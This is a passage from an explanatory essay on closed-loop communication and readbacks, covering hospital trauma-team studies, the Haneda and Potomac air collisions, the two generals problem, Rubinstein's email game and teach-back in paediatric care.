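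A controller also begins each instruction with a call sign. Members of a hospital team may not know each other's names, because many teams consist of whoever is carrying the emergency pager that day. The teams in the Swedish study had nine to 14 members. *Non-technical skills and teamwork in trauma* therefore recommends a briefing before the patient arrives, so people can learn names and agree on roles.

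In the real cases that Fornander and colleagues transcribed, staff addressed 17% of their remarks to the whole room. Someone who says that the systolic blood pressure is 80 is informing everyone, and may also be hinting that somebody should act. It isn't obvious who should repeat the figure back. If everyone does, the room gets noisier, but if nobody does, the speaker can't tell whether the person who most needed the figure heard it. AHRQ advises letting the whole team hear a call-out but directing it to one person by name, which is a sensible compromise.

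It helps when team members can see each other. Gjøvikli and Valeberg (2023), in *Closed-Loop Communication in Interprofessional Emergency Teams*, found that staff at a Norwegian hospital closed more loops when the speaker made eye contact. A leader can also watch a nurse reach for the right drawer, and Fornander and colleagues think that such signs probably replace some spoken check-backs. They may be enough for a simple task. If the leader asks someone to cut off the patient's clothes and sees them pick up the scissors, a check-back would add very little. But a leader who sees a nurse filling a syringe can't tell from that whether she heard "fifty" or "fifteen".

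Bhangu and colleagues could not always tell from the video whether a team member had silently accepted a message or never heard it. Studies that count only spoken replies may therefore make teams look worse than they are.

### How often teams close the loop

*Communication in interdisciplinary teams* (Härgestam, Lindkvist and colleagues, 2013) gives the best-known low figure for how often teams close the loop. It covers 16 six-person trauma teams, recorded in the emergency room of a Swedish hospital as they treated a mannequin simulating a patient with severe blood loss. The doctors and nurses worked in their usual roles and had been asked to watch a short video that stressed the importance of closing loops. They made 319 call-outs, about 20 per team, and closed 45 of them (14%), an average of fewer than three per team.

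Gjøvikli and Valeberg watched 120 anaesthesia staff in 60 real emergency teams and recorded 1,626 call-outs, 45% of which led to a closed loop. Staff closed loops more often for drug orders than for other call-outs, and more often in cardiac arrest teams than in trauma teams.

The definitions explain some of the differences between studies.

| Study | Teams | What counted as a closed loop | Result |
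|---|---|---|---|
| Härgestam and colleagues | 16 simulated trauma teams | Call-out, check-back, and the sender's confirmation | 14% of 319 call-outs |
| El-Shafy and colleagues | 89 real paediatric trauma cases | Audible order to a particular person, check-back, and the leader's acknowledgement | 26% of 387 orders |
| Gjøvikli and Valeberg | 60 real emergency teams | Observers recorded call-outs, check-backs and confirmations | 45% of 1,626 call-outs |
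| Ryan and colleagues | Real trauma cases | Audible repetition of the order, before or after giving the drug | 74% of 151 drug orders |
| Fornander and colleagues | 4 real trauma cases | At least two steps of a loop; a bare "yes" did not count as a check-back | 3.6% of all remarks |

The 74% is high only because Ryan and colleagues did not require the leader to reply or the nurse to speak before giving the drug. They accept that a stricter definition would have given a lower figure. If the 60 cases they timed were typical, nurses repeated only about a third of drug orders early enough to prevent a mistake.

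The 3.6% is not comparable with the other figures. Fornander and colleagues divided by everything said, including questions and answers, so even a team that closed every loop would have had a low percentage. They also left out call-outs that nobody answered, which are the most important ones to count in a closure rate.

Bhangu and colleagues counted the loops that staff completed and those they began but did not finish. The medians were 5 completed and 1.5 incomplete loops in the less severe cases, and 9 and 2 in the more severe ones. Teams finished most of the loops they started, but a loop in this study needed only a message and a repetition that confirmed understanding, which is easier to achieve than the three steps in the 2013 study.

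Even with similar definitions, the results would probably differ. Gjøvikli and Valeberg watched only anaesthesia staff, who give many of the drugs, while Härgestam and colleagues counted call-outs by everyone in the team. The effect of simulation is less clear. Fornander and colleagues found a larger share of loops in simulated cases than in real ones (7.7% against 3.6%), and suspect that people use the approved form more when they think someone is assessing them. But the lowest closure rate in the table comes from a simulation.

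### Whether training changes the habit

Nearly three-quarters of the participants in the 2013 study had previous trauma team training, but they closed loops no more often than the others. Härgestam and colleagues also cite earlier research on resuscitation teams that used closed loops successfully in training but not at real cardiac arrests.

Staff who had attended at least two structured trauma courses closed loops about three times as often as those who had attended none (ratio 3.17, 95% confidence interval 1.22 to 8.24). These courses mainly teach the order in which to examine and treat an injured patient. Härgestam and colleagues suggest that people who are confident about the medical side may find teamwork easier. This is plausible, but staff who choose to attend several courses may also differ from their colleagues in other ways.

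Ulmer, Lutz and Müller (2022) had a more encouraging result in *Communication patterns during routine patient care in a pediatric intensive care unit*. They observed nurses caring for real patients before and after one day of simulation training, and found significantly better closed-loop communication afterwards. Observing real care is a more useful test than another simulation, but a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out the effect of other changes on the ward.

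Some trainers try to make team leaders rely on speech by removing visual cues. In a randomised trial, *Blindfolding Improves Communication in Inexperienced Residents Undergoing ACLS Training* (2021), some new doctors wore a blindfold when they led practice resuscitations and others practised in the usual way. A blindfolded leader can't see a nod or a nurse picking up a syringe, and so has to get the answer in words. Improvement in training is a modest result, though, because staff seem to drop closed-loop communication easily elsewhere.

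*AutoCLC* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents an AI system that assesses closed-loop communication in simulation training, which may make feedback easier to provide in future. The paper describes a loop as a call-out that the receiver acknowledges with a check-back. If trainers score only those two steps, nurses may learn to repeat orders, but leaders may not learn to listen to what is repeated.

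### Faster tasks

El-Shafy and colleagues provide the main evidence on speed. Orders took an average of 3.85 minutes to complete, and teams completed closed-loop orders sooner than other orders (hazard ratio 3.6, 95% confidence interval 2.5 to 5.3).

A hazard ratio compares how quickly an event happens in two groups, considering at each moment only the cases where it has not happened yet. If 100 open-loop orders and 100 closed-loop orders are still waiting, and the team completes five of the open-loop orders in the next few seconds, a ratio of 3.6 means that it completes about 18 of the closed-loop orders in the same time. El-Shafy and colleagues describe this as completing orders "3.6 times sooner", but that is strictly correct only if the rate of completion stays constant over time.

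The difference is large and the interval around it is fairly narrow, but nobody assigned orders to be open or closed. Leaders may take more care to name someone and wait for an answer when an order is urgent, and the team would hurry with an urgent order anyway. A nurse with free hands can reply and start work at once, while a busy one may do neither.

The timing of the check-back could also exaggerate the effect. If nurses in this hospital often repeated orders while carrying them out, as they did in the hospital that Ryan and colleagues studied, a delay in starting an order would have kept its loop open. Closing the loop may still save time, particularly by making clear who is responsible for the task. Measuring how much time it saves would require a trial that varies how leaders give their orders.

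### Better recall

In another experiment, researchers tested whether doctors remember information better if they read it back. They ran 88 simulations in which recovery nurses and anaesthetic assistants received facts about a patient. A crisis then forced them to call an anaesthetist who knew nothing about the case. The researchers watched videos of the simulations and noted each time someone mentioned one of the facts and whether the anaesthetist repeated it, responded in another way or did not respond.

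Anaesthetists who read a fact back were 8.27 times as likely to know it afterwards as those who did not reply. Those who gave another spoken reply were 3.16 times as likely. These are presumably odds ratios, because the probability could not be 8.27 times as high if anaesthetists knew more than about 12% of the facts they did not reply to.

The results suggest that repeating a fact helps people remember it more than saying "OK" does, but the anaesthetists chose what to repeat. They probably picked facts they had heard clearly and thought important, which they might have remembered anyway.

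Healy and Schneider found that repeating a spoken message made it harder to follow, but only when the message had at least four commands. A nurse who reports one allergy or one blood pressure gives the listener much less to repeat. If these results are right, staff should pass on a few facts at a time and wait for each readback.

### Errors and patient outcomes

El-Shafy and colleagues conclude that closed-loop communication prevents medical errors, but they measured time to completion, not errors. Ryan and colleagues cite a survey in which 14% of healthcare professionals said they had seen a medication error that arose because someone misheard or misunderstood a spoken order. There is no good estimate of how many such errors closed-loop communication prevents in a working hospital.

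None of these studies shows that more patients survive or recover when teams close more loops. Saving a few seconds on an order could matter a great deal to a patient who is bleeding heavily but hardly at all to one who needs a tetanus injection, and the same average may include both kinds of order. Researchers would need very large numbers of cases to detect an effect on survival, because so much else determines whether a badly injured patient lives.

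### Slower decisions in sixteen trauma teams

More loops might slow a team down. Härgestam, Lindkvist and colleagues (2016), in *Trauma teams and time to early management*, reused the recordings of the 16 Swedish teams to measure how long each took to decide that the simulated patient needed surgery. Eight teams took between 239 and 770 seconds. The other eight had not decided when the instructor stopped the exercise at 15 minutes.

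Each additional loop started by the leader was associated with quicker decisions (hazard ratio 3.88), while each additional loop or call-out by other team members was associated with slower ones (hazard ratios 0.23 and 0.82, respectively). At any moment before a decision, a team with one more leader-initiated loop was nearly four times as likely to decide in the next few seconds as an otherwise identical team.

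The confidence interval for the leader's loops runs from 1.02 to 14.69. A ratio of 1 means no difference, so the data are consistent with anything from almost no benefit to a very large one. The interval for members' loops, 0.08 to 0.71, is further from 1, but the analysis's three estimates are based on only eight decisions.

The size of the estimates is another reason for caution. They imply that three more loops begun by team members would multiply the rate of deciding by $0.23^3$, or about 0.012, a reduction of almost 99%. Three short exchanges in 15 minutes are unlikely to have that large an effect. More likely, the loops coincided with some other difficulty, or the model fits the peculiarities of a few teams.

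Indecision may have been such a difficulty and may have produced some of the talk. The eight teams that reached a decision closed 15 loops in total, compared with 30 for the eight that did not. The fastest team closed one loop and made nine call-outs, while two of the teams that never decided closed seven loops each. A team that is unsure what is wrong with the patient has more to ask and report, and a team that has not decided by the end has spent the full 15 minutes on the question.

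#### The overload explanation and its critics

Härgestam and colleagues suggest that the talking itself caused delay. If everyone calls out findings, gives instructions and debates options, people may receive conflicting commands and nobody may seem to be in charge. A full three-step loop also takes longer than a simple acknowledgement, and busy staff may find it inconvenient. Härgestam and colleagues point out that an earlier study that linked closed loops to better task distribution counted only the first two steps.

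In BMJ Open's *Peer Review History*, reviewer Joaquim Havens, a doctor in Boston, objected that the result rested on only eight teams and that the 15-minute cut-off had biased it. The researchers replied that their method also used the undecided teams, since it accounts for the 15 minutes each went without a decision. They were right about the method, but the small number of decisions still limits what the method can show.

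Richard Falcone, a doctor in Cincinnati, objected to judging communication by a single decision. A nurse who interrupts to report a second injury may delay the decision to operate and still help the patient. The extra talk might also have led to better fluid treatment or exposed a danger that the leader had missed. In response, the researchers softened their conclusion and removed a speculative sentence about overload from it, though they kept overload as an explanation in their discussion.

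Falcone's objection seems the stronger of the two. The simulated patient was bleeding heavily, so a quick decision was probably a good one, but teams in real cases do not know in advance that the obvious diagnosis is right. A leader who saved time by discouraging nurses from speaking might also miss a warning that a dose was wrong. The study gives some reason to keep exchanges short and to have a clear leader, but it is weak evidence for asking the rest of the team to say less.

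### Choosing which messages need a full loop

Teams can reduce the load by shortening the check-back rather than dropping it. Fornander and colleagues cite a study of obstetric teams in which the best performers used closed loops, but in a shorter form than textbooks recommend. A check-back such as "Fifty fentanyl IV" still lets the leader hear the number, the drug and the route. It leaves out the unit, which is safe only if everyone is using the same one.

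Hospitals could also list the items that staff must always repeat, as aviation authorities do for pilots. Ryan and colleagues found no clear standard for what a spoken order should contain in a resuscitation, so doctors, nurses, pharmacists and a safety specialist at their hospital had to agree on one. Drugs and blood would be a natural start for the list, because a dose, like an altitude, has to be exactly right and is easy to mishear. Norwegian staff already seem to treat drug orders differently, since they closed more loops for them than for other call-outs.

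## When the readback is correct and the understanding is wrong

A list of required items makes a receiver more likely to repeat the right words, but the receiver can repeat them all and still misunderstand the instruction. On 2 January 2024, a coast guard crew at Tokyo's Haneda airport heard all of a controller's instruction and read it back correctly, but misinterpreted it. Less than a minute later, they taxied onto a runway where an airliner was about to land. A year later, an army helicopter crew near Washington twice told a controller that they could see another aircraft, then collided with the one the controller meant. They had missed some of the controller's words and were probably looking at the wrong aircraft.

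### "Number one" at Haneda

The coast guard's DHC-8, a turboprop with six people on board, was taking relief supplies to Niigata after the previous day's earthquake on the Noto Peninsula. According to the Japan Transport Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Interim Report* (2024), a generator fault had delayed it. The captain wanted to hurry, partly so that his crew could get home. It was dark, and several other departing aircraft were ahead of them on the taxiway to runway 34R.

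At 17:44:56 the tower controller cleared a Japan Airlines Airbus A350 to land on runway 34R. The coast guard crew did not hear this because they had not yet switched to the tower frequency. When they called 14 seconds later, the controller answered, "Number one, taxi to holding point C5." A holding point is where an aircraft on a taxiway stops and waits before entering the runway. Taxiway C5 meets 34R some way from its end, so the instruction let the crew leave the queue.

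The controller used "number one" to mean that the coast guard aircraft would be the next to take off, after the A350 landed and before another airliner did. The next aircraft in the queue was leaving on a long-haul flight, and its wake might have disturbed the second landing.

The first officer read back, "To holding point C5, JA722A. Number one, thank you." The controller found no error in the readback and saw the aircraft heading for C5.

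The captain thought they now had permission to enter the runway. He had told the airport's flight information officer that they were carrying relief supplies, and he assumed the controllers were giving them priority for that reason. The controller knew about the supplies but had decided that the flight did not need priority. The captain and the controller both understood that the coast guard aircraft was moving ahead of others in the queue, and the captain's explanation for this made his reading of "number one" more convincing to him.

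The phrase "number one" was ambiguous. Japan's air traffic control standards included a set phrase for telling a crew its place in the landing order, but none for the take-off order. Controllers numbered landings and take-offs separately, so an aircraft could be "number one" for take-off and still have to wait for another to land. A crew that hadn't heard the A350's landing clearance could easily take "number one" to mean it was next to use the runway.

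The pilots did check the instruction with each other. The captain repeated "Number one" and "C5", then said "No problem", and the first officer agreed. They left out "holding point", the words that told them where to stop. About six minutes earlier, at another runway, the captain had confirmed the whole instruction, "hold short of Runway 34L". But repeating "holding point" might not have helped, since the first officer had just said it to the controller. As with the three pilots at Naha, their agreement showed only that they understood the instruction the same way.

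At 17:45:25, 48 seconds before the aircraft passed the holding point, the captain called for the checklist that coast guard crews complete after receiving permission to enter a runway. The call showed that he had taken the instruction as that permission, but nobody in the tower could hear him. In a second progress report, from December 2025, the Japan Transport Safety Board says it is analysing the mismatch between the first officer's correct readback and the use of this checklist, along with the captain's fatigue and whether the pilots had checked with each other that no aircraft was on final approach.

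The aircraft passed the holding point at 17:46:13. Two seconds earlier, a colleague in the radar room had asked the tower controller to accept closer spacing between arriving aircraft, and the controller had looked down at a screen to consider the request. The coast guard crew lined up on the runway and waited there for about 40 seconds. The captain later remembered hearing "line up and wait" and then a take-off clearance, but the recordings contain neither.

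#### The unnoticed warning

At 17:46:20 a monitoring system detected that both aircraft were due to occupy the runway. It turned the runway yellow on the tower's displays. The warning stayed on until just after the collision, but it made no sound and the controller did not notice it. Tower staff had come to distrust the system because it often gave warnings when nothing was wrong, and they had no rules or training on how to respond.

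About 15 seconds before the collision, another colleague in the radar room saw what looked like the coast guard aircraft on the runway. The colleague assumed that the A350 would have to abandon its landing, and asked the tower what was happening to the A350. The controller heard the question but could see nothing wrong with the A350, so did not understand why anyone was asking. A question about the coast guard aircraft would have been more likely to direct the controller's attention to the runway.

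The A350 touched down and struck the coast guard aircraft at 17:47:27. Five of the six people on the coast guard aircraft died, and its captain was seriously injured. All 379 people on the A350 escaped before fire destroyed it.

The Japan Transport Safety Board considers it highly probable that both coast guard pilots took the instruction to taxi to the holding point as permission to enter the runway, but it has not settled why. A row of red stop lights across the taxiway might have made them doubt that they had permission, but the lights were out of service, and controllers normally used them only in poor visibility. In December 2025 the Board still had to hold a hearing and invite comments from those involved and from other countries, and it does not appear to have published a final report by early December 2026.

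### "In sight" near Washington

On 29 January 2025 a US Army Black Hawk helicopter and American Airlines flight 5342, a CRJ700 regional jet, collided over the Potomac River beside Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people on board the two aircraft. The NTSB's final report mostly blames problems that no readback could have fixed, including a helicopter route that the FAA had placed too close to a runway's approach path. It also blames an air traffic system that relied too heavily on pilots to see and avoid each other. But the last two minutes of radio traffic show how a controller can get a confident reply from a crew that has missed important information.

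Just under two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter crew that the jet was south of the Wilson Bridge at 1,200 feet, "circling" to runway 33. Most aircraft that evening were flying straight towards runway 1. "Circling" meant the jet would turn away from that path and approach runway 33 from across the river, over the helicopter's route. Because of poor radio reception, the crew heard "for runway three three" but not "circling".

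The instructor pilot replied that he had the traffic in sight and asked for visual separation, which meant the helicopter crew would be responsible for staying clear of the jet. The controller approved. The jet was 6.5 nautical miles away, one of five aircraft approaching from the south, and each would have looked like a point of light. When investigators later watched the same approach through night vision goggles, they found it hard to tell which aircraft was closest to the bridge.

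The NTSB concludes that the instructor had not positively identified the jet and probably picked out the wrong light. He answered almost at once and never pointed the jet out to the other pilot, although the crew had discussed other nearby objects earlier in the flight. He also had little reason to expect traffic for runway 33, where only 5 to 7% of northbound arrivals had landed the previous year.

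Twenty seconds before the collision, as an automatic conflict alert sounded in the tower, the controller asked the helicopter crew whether they had the CRJ in sight. Three seconds later the controller told them to pass behind it. One of the helicopter pilots pressed the transmit button for 0.8 seconds and blocked the words "two five pass behind that". The instructor said again that he had an aircraft in sight and asked for visual separation, and the controller agreed. The instructor was answering the question about the CRJ, but his reply also sounded like a reasonable response to the instruction to pass behind it, which he had missed.

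If the controller had insisted on a readback of "pass behind", the crew would have learned that they had missed an instruction. But only about 15 seconds remained, and a second exchange would have used several of them. The NTSB thinks the controller should instead have sent each crew a safety alert with the other aircraft's position and instructions for avoiding it.

A readback would have done even less to reveal that the instructor was looking at the wrong light. He could have repeated the controller's whole description of the jet while looking at another aircraft, just as Bob, in Clark and Schaefer's example, could repeat "She's leaving" while thinking of Diane. Six seconds before the collision, the instructor told the other pilot to come left, adding, "I think that's why he's asking." Moving left would have taken them further from the aircraft approaching runway 1, but flight 5342 was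 on their left.

### How much a correct echo proves

An example with invented numbers shows how much a sender can learn from an echo. Out of 1,000 instructions, receivers mishear 10, misinterpret 10 and understand the other 980. Those who understand or misinterpret an instruction all echo it correctly, because they heard the right words. Of the 10 who mishear, nine echo the wrong words and so reveal the error. The tenth might be a cockpit crew in which the pilot on the radio reads back "one zero thousand" correctly but the pilot at the controls has heard eleven.

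| What the receiver did | Instructions | Correct echoes | Wrong echoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understood | 980 | 980 | 0 |
| Misheard | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Misinterpreted | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 991 | 9 |

Before hearing any reply, the sender faces a 20 in 1,000 risk of a misunderstanding, or 2%. If the echo is correct, the instruction is one of the 991 in the third column, and 11 of those are misunderstandings:

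$$P(\text{misunderstood} \mid \text{correct echo}) = \frac{1 + 10}{980 + 1 + 10} \approx 1.1\%$$

The echo has removed a little less than half of the risk. Ten of the 11 remaining cases, or 91%, are misinterpretations.

For every 980 instructions understood, 10 are misheard and 10 are misinterpreted. Counting only those read back correctly leaves one misheard instruction but all 10 misinterpreted ones. A correct readback therefore gives the sender good reason to worry less about mishearing, but not about misinterpretation.

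How much the total risk falls depends on the mix of errors. The next table keeps the total at 20 misunderstandings and assumes that one in ten misheard instructions still gets a correct readback.

| Misheard | Misinterpreted | Risk before the echo | Risk after a correct echo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 1 | 2% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 10 | 2% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 19 | 2% | 1.9% |

Altitudes and radio frequencies probably belong near the top of this table, because pilots often mishear digits but usually know what they mean. An expression such as "number one" belongs nearer the bottom. Radio recordings can't show how errors divide between mishearing and misunderstanding, because a correct readback sounds the same whether or not the pilot has understood the instruction. The error rates researchers have counted from recordings therefore mostly measure mishearing.

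The count also assumes that the sender notices every wrong echo. If a controller misses three of the nine, a little below the share Cardosi found was missed in control towers, 14 of the 1,000 instructions remain misunderstood instead of 11. Better listening could bring that back down to 11. Repeating the same words a second or third time would help very little, because the 10 misinterpretations would remain even if every misheard instruction produced a wrong echo and the controller caught them all.

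### The coordinated attack problem

Computer scientists and economists have studied a different limit on confirmation, which applies when messages can get lost. The computer scientist Jim Gray described the problem in 1978 with a story about two generals. Their armies are camped on hills on either side of a valley held by the enemy. The armies will win if they attack together, but either will lose if it attacks alone. The generals can communicate only by sending a messenger through the valley, where the enemy may capture him. Neither general will attack unless he is certain the other will too.

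The first general sends the message "Attack at dawn." She can't be sure it will arrive, and if it doesn't, the second general will stay in camp, so sending it isn't enough reason for her to attack.

Suppose the messenger gets through. The second general knows the plan, but he also knows that the first general is waiting to hear whether he received it, so he sends the messenger back with an acknowledgement. Now he can't be sure that the acknowledgement will reach her. If the enemy captures the messenger on the way back, she will stay in camp, and he would be attacking alone.

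If the acknowledgement arrives, she knows he has the plan. But he doesn't know that she knows, so she acknowledges his acknowledgement, and then she doesn't know whether hers arrived.

More messages do not solve the problem. Suppose the generals have a plan that leads them to attack after some number of messages are delivered, and take the smallest number that is enough. The general who sent the last of these messages can't tell whether it arrived, and so must attack either way. The other general must then attack even if it didn't arrive, because the plan never lets one of them attack alone. The last message was therefore unnecessary, which contradicts the assumption that this was the smallest number. The only plan that avoids this contradiction is one in which they attack without any messages.

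Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, explain the result by what the generals know about each other. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. When the first message arrives, the second general learns the plan. When the reply arrives, the first general learns that the second knows the plan. When the next message arrives, the second general learns that the first knows this. Each delivery adds one level, but common knowledge has infinitely many. Halpern and Moses prove that people can't attain common knowledge when communication is not guaranteed, and that actions that must happen together require it.

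The same problem occurs in closed-loop communication in a hospital. After saying "Correct," the doctor knows that the nurse heard the order, but not that the nurse heard the confirmation. The nurse could acknowledge the confirmation with a fourth message, but then wouldn't know whether the doctor had heard it.

### Rubinstein's electronic mail game

The generals insist on certainty, but in a game the economist Ariel Rubinstein published in 1989, the players want only the best average result and still fail to coordinate.

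Two players each choose A or B. On most days A is the right choice for both, and on the others B is. If both make the right choice, each receives an amount *M*. A player who chooses B while the other chooses A loses a larger amount, *L*. A player who chooses A never loses anything.

| Choices (first player, second player) | Payoffs on an A day | Payoffs on a B day |
|---|---|---|
| A, A | *M*, *M* | 0, 0 |
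| A, B | 0, −*L* | 0, −*L* |
| B, A | −*L*, 0 | −*L*, 0 |
| B, B | 0, 0 | *M*, *M* |

Only the first player learns what kind of day it is. On a B day, her computer automatically sends a message to the second player's computer, which automatically confirms it. The first computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a small chance of getting lost, and the exchange stops when one is lost. Each player then sees how many messages their own computer has sent and chooses what to do.

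Suppose *M* is 10, *L* is 20, one day in five is a B day, and one message in 100 is lost.

1. If the first player's computer has sent nothing, it is an A day, and she chooses A.
2. If the second player's computer has sent nothing, it is either an A day (a chance of 0.8) or a B day on which the first message got lost (0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002). It is almost certainly an A day, so he chooses A.
3. Suppose the first player's computer has sent one message and received no confirmation. Either her message got lost (a chance of 1%) or the confirmation did (0.99 × 1% = 0.99%). The first is slightly more likely, at 50.25%, and in that case the second player has seen nothing and will choose A. Choosing B would bring her at best 0.4975 × 10 − 0.5025 × 20, a loss of about 5. Choosing A brings her 0, so she chooses A.
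4. Suppose the second player's computer has sent one confirmation and heard nothing more. It is slightly more likely that his confirmation got lost than that the next message did. If his got lost, the first player is in the position described in step 3 and will choose A. By the same sum, he should choose A too.

The same argument applies at every later step. However many messages get through, both players choose A, even when both know it is a B day. Rubinstein found it hard to believe that real people would still choose A if their screens showed that their computers had sent 17 messages.

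Confirmations can make things worse in this game. If the first player could send only one message and could not receive a confirmation, she could choose B after sending it, and the second player could choose B on receiving it. Neither would have a reason to change. She would gain 10 on 99 B days out of 100 and lose 20 on the other, an average of 9.7. Automatic confirmations undermine this arrangement, because a missing confirmation makes her doubt that her first message arrived.

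### Enough confidence to act

Readbacks can still be useful despite both results, because people rarely need the unlimited certainty that the generals demand. They need enough confidence for the decision in front of them, which is also the idea behind Clark's grounding criterion. In the version with one message, the first player should choose B as long as 0.99*M* is greater than 0.01*L*, meaning that the loss from a failure is less than 99 times the gain from a success. If the loss is greater than that, she needs a more reliable channel or a confirmation before she acts, but not an endless series of confirmations.

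A formal procedure helps by setting in advance where the exchange ends. A pilot who has read back an altitude can start to climb without asking whether the controller heard the readback. If no readback comes, the controller can call again, because the two don't have to act at the same moment, unlike the generals in the two generals problem. Aviation can also make the safe action the default. A crew that hasn't received clearance to enter a runway should stay where it is, so a lost message causes a delay rather than a fatal accident.

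Lost messages do cause accidents, and the blocked words near Washington contributed to one. But Halpern and Moses studied whether a message arrives, not whether both sides understand it the same way. Suppose the two generals have a telephone line that never fails. The first says "Attack at dawn," the second repeats it, and each can be sure that the other heard. She means first light and he means sunrise, half an hour later, so her army attacks alone even though they have common knowledge of the words.

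The situation at Haneda was closer to that of the generals with the telephone. The instruction and the readback both arrived, and both sides knew which words had passed between them. Even if the controller had added "readback correct" and the crew had acknowledged it, they might still not have discussed whether "number one" allowed the aircraft onto the runway.

### Whether a readback can end the sender's doubt

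A correct readback might do harm if it leads the sender to stop checking. Some relaxation is justified because the risk has fallen, from 2% to 1.1% in the invented example, but the sender may act as though it had fallen to almost nothing.

The same example shows roughly how large the effect would have to be. Suppose that, without readbacks, a controller who watches the aircraft closely catches half of the 20 misunderstandings in time, leaving 10. Readbacks let the controller correct nine of the misheard instructions at once, so only 11 misunderstandings remain to catch by watching. If the controller watches as closely as before, five or six get through. If the controller stops watching, all 11 get through, one more than with no readbacks. Readbacks would therefore do more harm than good only if they led the controller to stop watching almost completely.

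Of the 10 misinterpretations, close watching without readbacks would still miss five. Readbacks catch none of them, so if using readbacks makes people less vigilant, more than five will get through. A readback can therefore make an exchange safer on average while making an accident like Haneda more likely.

The evidence that this happens is suggestive but thin. The Japan Transport Safety Board lists the correct readback, along with the sight of the aircraft turning towards C5 as instructed, among the likely reasons the controller did not notice the aircraft entering the runway, but says it needs to analyse the causes further. In its account of the Washington collision, the NTSB says that people process expected events quickly and with little effort, and gives a pilot correctly reading back a clearance as an example. It thinks the Washington controller expected the helicopter to stay clear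 because the instructor had said he could see the jet. The instructor's statement could have reassured the controller in much the same way as a correct readback.

Both accounts are reconstructions of accidents, and other explanations are possible. The Haneda controller was watching seven aircraft and dealing with a colleague's request when the coast guard crew passed the holding point. Controllers can also be slow to notice unusual events even when nothing has falsely reassured them. The Haneda controller had 74 seconds to notice the coast guard aircraft. The NTSB cites a 2021 study by Crutchfield and colleagues in which experienced tower controllers took an average of 14 to 204 seconds to detect abnormal events, depending on the event.

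A simulator experiment could distinguish between these explanations. Some crews would read back an instruction correctly and then do something else, while others would make the same mistake after replying only "roger". If controllers took longer to notice the mistake after a correct readback, that would be good evidence that the readback had made them less watchful. The mistakes would need to be rare, because controllers who expected them would watch every aircraft closely.

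The exchange may also falsely reassure the receiver. The Haneda controller had no reason to object to the first officer's readback, and within seconds the pilots had told each other that there was no problem. If the first officer had read back "entering runway 34R", the controller would almost certainly have stopped them.

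## Checks that test understanding instead of hearing

A receiver can repeat an instruction word for word and still misinterpret it, so a better check makes them say something that would be different if they had misunderstood. Hospitals have tested one such check in randomised trials by having patients and parents explain their instructions in their own words. In November 2026 the FAA recommended another, in which pilots name each runway just before they cross it.

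### Five checks on one instruction

Suppose a supervisor in a plant's control room radios Lee, who is out among the machinery, and says, "Start pump B when pump A is down." She means that A must have stopped, because running both could burst the pipe they share. Lee thinks "down" means turned down to half speed. He repeats the instruction word for word, so his readback doesn't reveal the mistake. The five other checks below could, and they are ordered roughly from least to most effort.

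Lee could repeat the instruction in his own words: "Once A is running slowly, I'll start B." This takes hardly longer than an echo, and the supervisor can hear the misunderstanding. But the paraphrase has to replace the ambiguous word. "When A's down, I'll get B going" keeps "down", so it reveals no more than the echo did.

Lee could also say what he will do next, such as "I'm turning A down to half speed, then starting B." A plan often includes details that the instruction left out, here the speed, and the supervisor can compare them with what she wants. But Lee has to describe a step that depends on how he understood the instruction, because "I'm walking over to pump A" would be true whichever meaning he had in mind.

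The supervisor could ask Lee what would make him stop. If he says, "I'll hold off if A is still at full speed," she learns that he would start B with A at half speed. This question is especially useful for checking conditions, which people can leave out without saying anything false. A pilot who overlooks the time in "AT 1430 CLIMB TO FL350" can truthfully say that he will climb to FL350. If the controller asked what he was waiting for, he would say "Nothing," and the controller would know he had missed the time.

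A listener will find it harder to pass a check by echoing the instruction if the answer wasn't in it. The supervisor asks, "What will A's flow meter read when you start B?" and Lee says, "About half the usual flow." The right answer is zero. But she has to think of a question that would have a different answer under each meaning, and she may not have noticed that there are two meanings. Lee might also answer wrongly because he doesn't know the meter, even if he has understood the instruction.

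Finally, Lee could confirm again just before he acts. He calls from pump B, "A is at half speed, ready to start B," and the supervisor replies, "Don't start B. A has to stop first." This is the most demanding check because she has to be free to listen at that moment and he has to wait for her answer. But it can also catch mistakes made after the first exchange, such as forgetting a condition or walking to the wrong pump.

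Receivers can also check their own understanding by stating their interpretation as a question. "Down as in stopped?" lets the supervisor correct a wrong interpretation, while "Say again?" only gets the same words repeated. But Lee is confident he understood, so he has no reason to ask.

### Teach-back

In teach-back, a patient or carer explains the information in their own words, or demonstrates a skill such as measuring a dose. The clinician re-explains anything that was wrong or missing, then checks again. A nurse might say to a father, "I want to be sure I explained this clearly. How will you give her the medicine tonight?" If he answers, "A spoonful after dinner," the nurse can ask which spoon he means and show him the dosing syringe. *Utilizing the "teach-back" method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* recommends an opening like the nurse's, which focuses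 on how well the two are communicating and may make the patient less embarrassed.

Asking "Do you understand?" is quicker than teach-back, but patients often just say yes, as Feinberg, Ogrodnick and colleagues (2019) note in *Perception Versus Reality*. Patients don't seem to resent teach-back. The American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP) cites a study in which 100 patients watched videos of both approaches and strongly preferred it. Staff may find it harder. *Learning Teach-Back in clinical practice*, based on interviews and observation at an acute hospital, reports that some staff felt insecure when the conversation seemed unnatural.

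*Teach-Back-Based Interventions for Parents and Caregivers in Pediatric Healthcare* (Şenol, Ozcelik and Avcı, 2026) reviewed nine randomised trials with 1,299 participants. The benefits were clearest in three trials about giving liquid medicines to children.

| Outcome | With teach-back and other aids | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Dose wrong by more than 20%, daily medicine | 5.4% | 47.8% |
| Dose wrong by more than 20%, medicine given as needed | 15.6% | 40.0% |
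| Any dosing error at home | 30.4% | 54.2% |
| Carer could identify a safe dose two to three days later | 71% | 45% |

The differences are large, but teach-back may not account for most of them, because the trials combined it with other help, such as pictograms, dosing syringes and demonstrations. The last result is also uncertain, because the researchers could follow up only 35 of the 66 carers in one group and 62 of the 83 in the other. Şenol and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence as moderate for dosing and low for carers' knowledge of medicines.

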